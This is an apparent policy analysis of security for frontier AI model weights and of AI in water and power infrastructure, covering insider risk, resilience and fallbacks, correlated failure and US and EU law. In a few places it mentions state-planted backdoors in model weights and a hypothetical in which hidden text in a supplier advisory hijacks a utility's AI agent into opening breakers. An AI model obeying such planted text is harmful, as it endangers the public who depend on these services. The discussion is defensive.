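Critics object that a state can recruit someone who already has access. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and North Korean operatives have already used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies. The controls above were designed partly for this problem, since an output limit slows an employee as much as an outside hacker. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

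Vetting staff is harder for private employers because they have weaker powers than governments. Government investigators can examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and mental-health treatment, and false answers can bring legal penalties. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. Government vetting might help, but it would be intrusive and could drive away the researchers that developers most want to hire.

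Insiders can also steal the techniques behind better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to do this. A person can pass on some of these techniques in a brief conversation or learn them from a glimpse of a screen. This weakens the case for guarding weights alone. But a thief who knows a technique must still pay to train a model with it, whereas stolen weights can be used at once.

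Strict security also slows research. Inside a weight enclave, staff could not write and run code interactively, because every program would need testing and signing first. If only one developer accepts these limits, it may fall behind its rivals. IFP proposes building the chips, buildings and procedures now but using them only when a model is dangerous enough. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with the riskiest internal models, such as those without safeguards, so that most staff could keep working normally.

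Both ideas make the cost more manageable, but they postpone the hardest decision. When a model becomes dangerous enough to need SL5, its developer will probably be in a close race, which is when switching will be most expensive. If each company can decline to switch, the option offers weak protection unless its rivals are required to switch too.

Distillation gets around all these defences because it needs only the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues accept that even a secure weight module would not solve this problem for many uses. Developers can reveal less in each answer, for example by hiding the model's reasoning, and can limit the number of queries. An attacker must be able to query a model to distil it, so weight security protects unreleased models better than public ones.

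### How much is a short lead worth?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise a more basic objection. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best one was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

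Stealing a model gives a state an advantage roughly until an equally good model is freely available. On these figures, perfect protection for a newly released model would keep its general abilities from a hostile state for about three months and its hacking abilities for about six. That looks like a poor return on spending tens of billions of dollars.

The figures probably understate what a thief would gain, because they compare models that are already public. If a developer works with a model internally for four months before releasing it, a thief who takes it on the first day gains seven months. A secure data centre would also protect many successive models, so its cost should be compared with the value of keeping a lead for years. If distillation is one reason that open-weight models are so close, stopping it through better security would also widen that lead.

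Delaying attackers by a few months can help if defenders use the time. Software companies could use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers have one as good. But a water company that takes a year to install a repair would gain little from a six-month delay. The delay would matter more if AI began to automate its own development. If research moved at twice its normal pace, a three-month lead would equal six months of ordinary progress, and a state that stole the model could use it to speed up its own research.

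The short lead therefore makes SL5 hard to justify for models already on sale, though the case is stronger for unreleased models that can do AI research. SL3 and SL4 are easier to justify because developers could reach them sooner and mostly with their own money. SL3 would also stop criminals, who threaten every company.

Sabotage is a separate reason for strong protection, and it does not depend on the lead. An intruder who can reach the weights may be able to alter them as well as copy them. IFP gives the example of a hostile state planting a backdoor for use in wartime, which would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime. A utility relying on the altered model would be in danger even if an equally capable model were free to download.

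## The case for building infrastructure that survives AI failure

A utility that buys an AI model can't rule out a hidden backdoor, so some infrastructure specialists conclude that operators should stop relying on suppliers' promises. In their view, operators should assume that the AI will eventually be wrong, compromised or unavailable, and build systems that can maintain service when that happens.

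With this approach, nobody has to predict why the AI will fail, because the same backup works whether a model generates a false sensor reading, a foreign state has altered the model, or a political dispute cuts off access, as happened to the Treasury with Claude. But a backup doesn't protect secrets. A hospital that can work on paper for a week still can't make stolen patient records private again.

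### Why resilience comes first on this view

Pendleton and colleagues published *Load-Bearing* through the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December 2026, after a year of research. They point out that the grid and AI now depend on each other. A large blackout could take down the AI that a grid operator uses to plan repairs. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

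They therefore want governments and companies to act now, before changing course becomes too expensive. That rising cost is a forecast, but utilities' long struggle to secure their internet connections supports it.

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, reached a similar conclusion in November. It held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security community. It worries mainly about attackers who use AI, whereas Pendleton and colleagues worry more about the AI that operators install themselves. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover better basic security, AI-based defences for industrial equipment, and the ability to keep working through a disruption. They include stronger security requirements for new products, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and money for poorer operators, according to The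 IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Some of the coalition's members sell security products for industrial equipment, so they would profit from some of these recommendations.

There is also a technical reason to expect AI to fail during crises. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems cope with uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggle with cascading failures and crises outside their training assumptions. A model trained on ten years of ordinary storms has little relevant data when a storm brings down power lines that have never failed together. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore want AI to have only limited autonomy. Thapa and colleagues call a similar idea "bounded deployment", in which the operator restricts what the AI may do, what it can connect to, and how far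 the damage from a mistake can spread.

### The four principles from CISA and its partners

The most detailed practical advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries. NIST's draft Profile is for organisations of every kind, but this guidance is for those whose computers control physical equipment. It therefore distinguishes physical safety from security, since a system can keep out every intruder and still hurt someone.

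Under the principle "Understand AI", operators should learn how AI fails. A model can drift, becoming less accurate as the plant changes, for example after the operator replaces a pump. It can also raise false alarms, which distract staff and may shut down equipment unnecessarily. CISA also warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since they can make up plausible facts. Staff should learn to check the AI against something independent, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of the machine.

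In "Consider AI Use in the OT Domain", CISA asks operators to consider whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do. In its fictional example, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead succeeds only if it reduces downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. An operator that goes ahead should require vendors to disclose the AI in their products, report any sign that it can give bad advice, and let the operator switch it off. Data should flow from the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

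"Establish AI Governance and Assurance Frameworks" covers responsibility and testing. It recommends that operators try the AI on test equipment, then on realistic hardware that isn't in service, and only then in the plant. It also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant goes back to a system without AI. CISA admits that existing international AI standards are mostly about office computing and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment.

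The last principle covers oversight and failsafes for the times when the other precautions fail. Operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and define safe operating limits. They should also write down how to bypass or replace the AI and add its failure to their emergency plans. CISA says that people remain responsible for physical safety.

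The guidance is voluntary, and much of it depends on the supplier being honest and cooperative. A large power company can demand that a vendor disclose its AI features, but a town of 4,000 people probably has to accept the standard contract. Failsafes work even if the vendor's disclosures are false, so a small operator with time for only one principle should start with the last one, which covers failsafes.

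### The Homeland Security framework

A year earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security and its AI Safety and Security Board had tried to divide the work in their Roles and Responsibilities Framework, published on 14 November 2024. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes the separate duties it gave to cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Cloud providers were to protect their data centres and watch for suspicious activity. Developers were to design models securely and test them for dangerous abilities. Operators were to keep up ordinary security, monitor the AI's performance and be open about using it. Civil society groups would contribute research and help with standards, and government would support all this with its own rules and example.

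This division was sensible because each group got the tasks that only it could do. But the framework was voluntary, as Morrison Foerster (2025) noted, and it didn't last long as a working project. On 20 January 2025 the department's acting secretary dismissed all the members of its advisory committees. A letter to his successor, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), called this "brash and shortsighted". The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board itself from 7 March, and also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which companies and agencies had discussed threats in private.

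According to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), DHS intended the framework to be a living document. However, the board that helped write it no longer exists to revise it. CISA's principles, published nine months after the board ended, are addressed only to operators and leave most of developers' obligations to them to be set by contract.

### A pump at a water utility

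Suppose a small town pumps water up to a tower 40 metres above the pump. The tower holds 1,000 cubic metres, and the town uses about 100 an hour. The utility wants an AI model to set the pump's speed, using forecasts of demand and electricity prices. A slower pump can save money because the power it draws varies roughly with the cube of its speed. At 90% of full speed it needs about 73% of the power, although it also moves less water.

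The pump has a minimum useful speed too. The height it can push water to varies with the square of its speed, so if it can reach 60 metres at full speed, it needs about 82% of full speed to reach the tower at 40 metres (0.82² × 60 ≈ 40). Below that, the pump turns and heats up but delivers no water.

The utility could limit the AI to giving advice. Every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year, it recommends a speed and an operator accepts or rejects it. If one in 1,000 recommendations is dangerous and the operator catches 90% of those, three or four still get through each year. The real catch rate may be lower, since a person who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row tends to stop checking. CyberScoop gives the example of a model at a water treatment plant that misreads odd sensor data and makes a recommendation that ends up changing the chemical dosing. But an AI outage hardly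 matters in this setup if someone still knows how to set the speed by hand.

Alternatively, the AI could act by itself within hard limits. It sends a target speed to an ordinary controller, which accepts only gradual changes between 85% and 95%. A float switch in the tower starts a backup pump at full speed if the water falls to 500 cubic metres, and another switch stops all pumping at 950. The AI can't change any of these settings, and if it stops sending speeds, the controller runs the pump at a fixed speed.

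An attacker who took over the AI completely could then waste electricity, wear out the pump by constantly changing its speed, and keep the tower about half full. If the pumps then broke down, the town would have five hours of water instead of nine and a half. The utility can calculate this loss in advance and decide whether to accept it.

Hard limits can fail as well. During a big fire the town may need the main pump at full speed, so staff must be able to override the limit. A float switch can stick, and unless someone tests it, nobody will notice until it is needed. If the AI and the backup read the same level sensor, one false reading will make both fail.

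With free control, the AI can start and stop the pumps and change the limits. An error or a hostile command could then empty the tower in under ten hours, and some damage would come much sooner. Suddenly stopping water moving at one metre a second can change the pressure in an iron main by around 10 bar, enough to burst a weak pipe. CISA warns that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators know about them. If the AI also manages the alarms, operators may first learn of a problem when a customer calls to report dry taps. If the AI's connection fails, the pumps may stop or keep following the last command, depending on a setting that everyone may have overlooked.

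The hard limits, such as a float switch, probably protect the town better than the operator's approval, because an operator can get tired or learn to trust the AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* argues more broadly that good solutions for resilience "will often come from non-cyber-oriented approaches". People are more useful for decisions that come up rarely, such as whether to lift a limit during a fire.

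### When everyone has the same model

A town can often borrow crews, generators or water tankers from its neighbours, but not if the neighbours have the same problem on the same day. So the number of utilities that depend on one model matters, even if the model is very reliable.

Suppose 100 utilities each have a separate controller that fails, on average, once in a hundred years. Each has a 1% chance of failing in any year, so the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year. Now suppose all 100 use one shared model, which also fails once in a hundred years. The expected number is still one a year, because there is a 1% chance of 100 failures, but the risk is very different because every utility fails at the same time.

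| In any one year | 100 separate controllers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no utility fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that at least ten fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 100 |

In most years the shared model looks better. A regulator who looked at ten years of records would probably see no failures from the shared model and about ten from the separate controllers, and might well conclude that sharing was safer.

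Partial separation helps less than one might expect. Suppose 10% of each controller's failures come from something all 100 controllers share, such as a software library, and the rest have separate causes. The chance that all 100 fail together is then about 0.1% a year, or once in a thousand years. That is a tenth of the chance with a single shared model, but still far higher than with fully separate controllers. Buying from 100 vendors wouldn't help much if they all built their products on the same developer's model.

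Ordinary software has already caused widespread disruption without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world on the same day. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* argues for mapping and stress-testing the systems behind AI so that a failure in one component doesn't spread.

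Utilities may still have good reason to share a model, because a large developer can afford more testing than a small vendor and can repair a flaw for everyone at once. If the shared model failed only once in a thousand years, the expected number of utility failures per year would fall from one to 0.1, though those failures would still hit every utility at the same time.

Utilities can keep most of these benefits by sharing the model but not the backup. Suppose the shared model fails everywhere, and each town's float switch has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others. On average five towns then lose their water instead of 100, few enough for their neighbours to help, and the chance of losing even 20 is negligible. This is probably the best argument for the approach, since a cheap local device reduces a national emergency to a few local ones. However, it depends on the switches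 failing independently, and a manufacturing defect common to all 100 would be another shared failure.

### How ready operators are

The best recent evidence comes from a 2026 survey of 696 people who work in industrial security. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked them whether their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Only 15% said yes, 34% said partly, and 40% didn't know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

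Security chiefs were much more confident. Every one who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the entire office network: 38% thought it could run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to get by temporarily on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, so the results don't strictly conflict. A plant can keep running for a day without its office network and still be unable to run for three days without its control system. The sample of security chiefs was also smaller. Most of their confidence is untested, since only 14% said their organisations routinely ran technical tests.

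The leaders also said that plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to do the work, must attend only 58% of practice exercises for industrial incidents, while the office security team must attend 83%.

Failures are becoming more common too. In the survey, 34% of respondents had suffered an incident in their industrial systems in the past year, 1.7 times the 2025 rate, and 72% of those incidents caused downtime. Respondents caught 41% of incidents within a day, down from more than half in the two previous years. Operators who answer a security survey aren't a random sample and may well be better prepared than the rest.

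Government checks have mostly covered basic security. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic legal requirements on risk assessments and emergency plans. That November its inspector general reported that a scan of 1,062 drinking-water systems had found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which together served about 27 million people. The scan covered only what was visible from the internet, so it couldn't show whether any of these systems could be run by hand.

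Rules vary by sector. Operators of America's high-voltage grid must have a backup for their control centres, be able to switch to it within two hours, and test it every year for at least two hours. Since January 2025, banks in the European Union have needed exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, and they must test the systems behind those functions yearly. America's health-privacy rules require hospitals to have a plan for working in an emergency, but those rules are mainly about protecting records. None of these rules was written with AI in mind, so a grid operator could run the same AI model in its main and backup control centres, pass the yearly test, and still lose both to one fault.

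### Attacks on industrial equipment

Attackers have started to use AI against these systems. On 19 August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. The hackers searched the internet for exposed controllers and disguised their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The agencies called this "an active threat", but they described reconnaissance and tool development, which come before any physical damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, and food and agriculture among the sectors at risk.

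Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Such tests don't measure how often criminals succeed with a model's help.

The largest recent wave of attacks didn't need AI. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that attackers targeted the operational technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026. Officials suspected a link to hackers backed by Iran, and the attacks reached at least a dozen states, according to *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (CBS News). By October the total had reached hundreds of systems. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices should never have been on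 the internet, had default passwords or none, and weren't separated from the rest of the network.

America has about 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences, according to experts interviewed for the CBS News report *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. This supports the case for taking ordinary precautions first. It also supports building for resilience, because nobody is going to secure them all soon. If AI makes attacks take less effort, attackers can target towns that were once too small to be worth it.

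### The cost of a fallback

Critics object that manual fallback is expensive and that skills fade. An operator pays for spare equipment and training every year, and in most years sees no benefit. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run the plant without it. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk, so in many places the fallback depends on a couple of people close to retirement.

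John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the OT Cyber Coalition's advice is excellent but that operators needed it 15 or 20 years ago. They can't easily replace many of their old systems, and sometimes can't even isolate them without serious disruption. He is probably right about existing equipment, but his objection is weaker for AI, because an operator that is only now adding a model can still choose what to connect it to. Similarly, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University argues that rebuilding energy infrastructure to meet AI's demand is an opportunity to build security in from the start (Regan, 2026, *Powering the Future*).

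A fallback can also be automated. CISA accepts a return to "traditional automation", which in the pump example means a fixed speed and a float switch. The utility may already own the older controller that the AI replaced, and would then only have to keep that controller connected and working.

Practicing without the AI is fairly cheap where the staff are still there. If the town ran its pump without AI for one eight-hour shift a month, it would do so for 96 hours a year, or 1.1% of the time. If the AI saves $50,000 a year, the town would lose about $550 of that. But if the town has used the AI to eliminate its night shift, it would have to pay someone to be there, and the wages could exceed everything the AI saves. In that case, much of the original saving came from giving up the staff who could run the pump without AI, and the town should have counted that loss when it decided to buy.

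Some evidence suggests that preparation speeds recovery. In the SANS survey, 46% of organisations that test their plans at least yearly and fully include industrial systems in their disaster planning said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run companies probably test more and also recover faster for other reasons.

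Suppliers are harder to replace than skills. Only 10% of respondents could carry on indefinitely if their main automation vendor disappeared, and 58% would be out of operation within a year. An AI model hosted on the vendor's servers could make this much worse, because it would stop working on the first day. That is a good reason for operators to follow CISA's advice and ask whether the product can run on their premises.

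Practicing work without AI doesn't help if the operator has used AI to reduce its physical safety margins. A town with excellent demand forecasts might decide not to build a second water tower, and a grid operator might run its lines closer to their limits. Staff could then remember how to work without the AI and still be unable to do it safely. Pendleton and colleagues' argument for acting early is most convincing here, because a utility can retrain staff in months but may need years to build a tower.

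## The case for legal duties and outside inspection

AI developers are tempted to spend too little on security because they save money immediately, while any harm comes later. If someone steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer loses customers and reputation, but patients who never dealt with the company may suffer most of the harm.

Suppose a control costs a developer $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $4.5 billion. On average the control saves $50 million a year, but only $5 million of that goes to the developer, so the developer loses money on it. The developer may know its models better than anyone and still have no financial reason to buy the control, so a law can fix this problem but better information can't.

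Voluntary promises are also easy to change, as Anthropic's revisions show, and the White House accord names no penalty for breaking them. Anthropic argues that a careful developer who stops alone only falls behind. This is a good argument for regulation, since a law covering every developer would remove the problem, at least among the companies it could reach.

Outsiders also need a legal right to inspect developers' records. A hospital can read that a developer requires two people to approve access to its model weights, but only someone who can demand the records can find out whether staff follow the rule.

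### What the law requires of developers

| Law | Who must comply | Security duty | Start | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and others the Commission selects | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher |
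| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, including those of safety components for power and water | Resistance to tampering, poisoning and evasion | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside products | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
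| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European Union's rules are the strictest of these. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks. The AI Act doesn't define "adequate" cybersecurity. The details are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, though Meta refused.

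Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each developer must state which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It must then protect the weights, limit access to them and test the defences. Anthropic's current standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so the code could require more of Anthropic than that standard does, depending on how strictly the EU's AI Office interprets "insider".

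The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights the public can download. If open-weight models are only about three months behind, the duty to guard a particular model could lapse a few months after its release. Letting the duty lapse is reasonable for protecting secrecy but less so for preventing sabotage, which matters to a utility however old its model is.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents and access to models, require fixes and impose fines. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. These penalties are large enough to change the calculation in the example above. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $60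 million, three times the cost of the control. At the same odds, California's maximum for a single violation would give an expected fine of $100,000.

So far, European enforcement has consisted largely of dialogue. The Commission calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice" and said this would not change in August. The EU AI Office may be too small to do much else. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A July 2026 amendment added to the office's work by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same corporate group as the underlying model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

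### Europe's delay for high-risk systems

The part of the AI Act that matters most to operators has not yet taken effect. It covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other uses. Providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and defend against attacks such as data poisoning. They will also have to report any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

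These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027, which leaves time to finish the technical standards on how companies can comply. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also attributes the delay to national governments setting up their supervisory bodies late. NIST's overlays are late too, so both binding rules and voluntary guidance lack finished standards.

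The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that solely improve performance or efficiency don't count. The provider of an AI that sets a town's pump speed to save electricity has an obvious reason to call it an efficiency tool, even though an error could empty the water tower. A regulator might still be able to include this system, because the original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people.

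Even when the rules apply, most providers of AI for infrastructure will assess their own compliance, without needing outside approval before sale. The Act therefore imposes legal duties and penalties for operators' AI, but requires much less outside inspection than people might expect from a binding law.

### The American states and China

SB 53 makes a developer's own framework legally binding. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and describe how they protect unreleased weights. The law also bans false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 revisions would probably have been lawful under this rule, since the company published and explained both.

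The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, but theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model and use it quietly for a year without the developer having to report the theft. The European code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

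An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a company's safety framework, which the company itself has the best claim to interpret. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards were for models that could also work alone for long periods.

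New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and puts them under a new office in the state's financial regulator. That regulator already supervises banks' cybersecurity, so the office may start with more relevant experience than California's emergency planners have.

China requires more checks before release. Since 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Much of this concerns the models' political output, so it does little to protect model weights or equipment such as water pumps. Separate cybersecurity rules require infrastructure operators to report major incidents within an hour, and since January 2026 the worst failures can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan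 (about $1.4 million).

### What Washington can do without a new law

The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give the government access to models before release and provides for a clearinghouse to share information, but participation is voluntary. Officials may learn a great deal from willing companies, but they learn least from the companies with the most to hide.

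In 2022, Congress passed a binding law on incident reporting, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But the duty starts only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and the rule was still under White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report.

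Poireault (2026), in *US*, reports an industry specialist's estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. They would have to keep records of an incident for two years. CISA could subpoena those that didn't report, and the government could take them to court. The 2024 draft covers hospitals and many utilities, including water systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

The draft doesn't settle when damage caused by AI must be reported. The law defines a cyber incident as something that endangers an information system, or the data on it, "without lawful authority". Suppose hidden text in a supplier's advisory makes a utility's AI agent open several breakers. The utility would probably have to report this because an outsider hijacked the agent. If the agent instead opened the same breakers by mistake, using permissions the utility gave it, the utility would probably have no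 duty to tell CISA, even though the same customers would lose power.

In the first hours, the utility may not know which of these happened. The 72-hour reporting period begins when it reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred, so a company with poor logs could keep believing that the agent had merely made a mistake, and the period would not begin. This would be common if most utilities can't reconstruct what an AI system read and did. A better rule would require companies to report any AI action that seriously disrupts a service and let investigators work out the cause later. The agencies' October guidance on "control incidents" already describes this category, but it is voluntary.

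The government can also impose security duties through its contracts. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reports that upcoming rules will require contractors to follow NIST's security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. The rules would cover AI companies that handle sensitive data for the government, but not the small water systems that have no federal contracts.

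The Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair and deceptive business practices. According to CBS News, it confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry could give published frameworks some legal force, because a company that promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it may be deceiving its customers.

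But the law on deception punishes broken promises, so a company is safest if it promises less. The commission also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, then seeks fines if the company violates it.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits went much further on 12 November 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger. A judge may well decide that a general consumer law can't justify so large a decision. But if the case proceeds far enough, the companies may have to hand over internal documents that no framework requires them to publish.

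### Hazard levels and resident examiners

Proposals in Congress would have the government sort models into hazard levels and place resident examiners inside the companies. Large banks already have resident examiners, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, where they can enter the control room on an ordinary day. An examiner at an AI developer could similarly pick a day at random and check who accessed the model's weights and who approved it, whereas a yearly audit gives staff time to prepare.

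Banking shows the limits of outside inspection. Silicon Valley Bank was under Federal Reserve supervision when it collapsed in March 2023. The Fed's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners need access to the building, the authority to order changes, and superiors who will support them.

Inspectors also need to understand the technology better than a bank examiner needs to understand loans, because an AI model can change completely in a few months. Few people have those skills, and developers can pay them far more than a government can. Hazard levels would be easier to start with, since the developers' own thresholds can serve as a first draft. The government could require all developers to use the same levels, much as OpenAI has proposed.

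### Should AI be a critical sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* bases the case on four tests that CISA proposed for new sectors: the sector's members must provide a common function, losing that function must do debilitating harm, existing rules must be inadequate, and the members must benefit from coordination.

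ARI's best argument on the second test is the danger of many sectors sharing a few models. On the fourth, it argues that coordination would fill a gap, because individual developers protect their own secrets but none can, on its own, see an attack across the whole industry or get warnings from an intelligence agency. Under the proposal, one federal agency would lead on AI, share threat information and identify the companies whose failure would do the most harm. ARI also says designation would make AI companies subject to CIRCIA.

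Designation as critical infrastructure brings practical help, often free of charge. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, says the benefits include incident response and real-time intelligence (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). He expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but perhaps within existing sectors such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will fight over which of them would lead. If large developers already belong to the information technology sector, CIRCIA may cover them without a new designation.

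The government has refused similar requests before. Officials decided against creating a space sector in 2024 because space systems were already part of many other sectors, and against a bioeconomy sector because its risks weren't unique enough. ARI replies that existing regulators covered space, while nobody has comparable authority over AI, and that threats such as the theft of model weights have no parallel elsewhere. This answers the bioeconomy objection better than the space one, because AI is spread through other sectors even more widely than satellites are.

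Designating a sector as critical also does less than supporters hope. Water has been a critical sector for decades, yet attackers reached hundreds of water systems in 2026. ARI's proposals to audit AI data centres and set enforceable security standards would do more, but Congress could pass them without creating a new critical sector.

ARI wants CISA to lead, but CISA is short-staffed. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce under President Trump and reduced its help to infrastructure operators. CISA is also not on the White House's new AI task force, and experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). If CISA had to serve another sector with the same staff, some of the wealthiest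 companies in the world would compete with small towns for its free assistance.

### Lessons from the power grid

America's high-voltage grid has had mandatory cybersecurity standards since 2008. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body under federal supervision, writes and enforces them, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

The first version of NERC's standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and applied only to those. In April 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, complained that only 29% of the companies that owned or ran power plants had listed even one critical asset, and fewer than 63% of transmission owners had. Since 2016, NERC has used fixed criteria, such as the size of a power plant, so companies have less room to exempt themselves.

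The power grid's early rules are the most useful precedent for AI. They let companies decide whether the rules applied to them, and a binding rule achieves little when companies can do that. SB 53 and Europe's amendment repeat this mistake. SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds, and the amendment gives weight to what a provider says its product is for.

Once the criteria were set, audits found problems that companies had little reason to publicise. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations at one company, which news reports identified as Duke Energy. It is harder to show that the standards prevented attacks, because no cyberattack has caused a large American blackout before or since they took effect.

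A 2018 law requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write emergency plans, but most of the systems that the Environmental Protection Agency later inspected fell short of these requirements. In 2023 the agency tried to add cybersecurity to states' regular inspections, then withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued. Grid companies are usually larger and richer than water systems, which explains part of the difference between the two sectors, but a legal duty still seems to change little without inspection.

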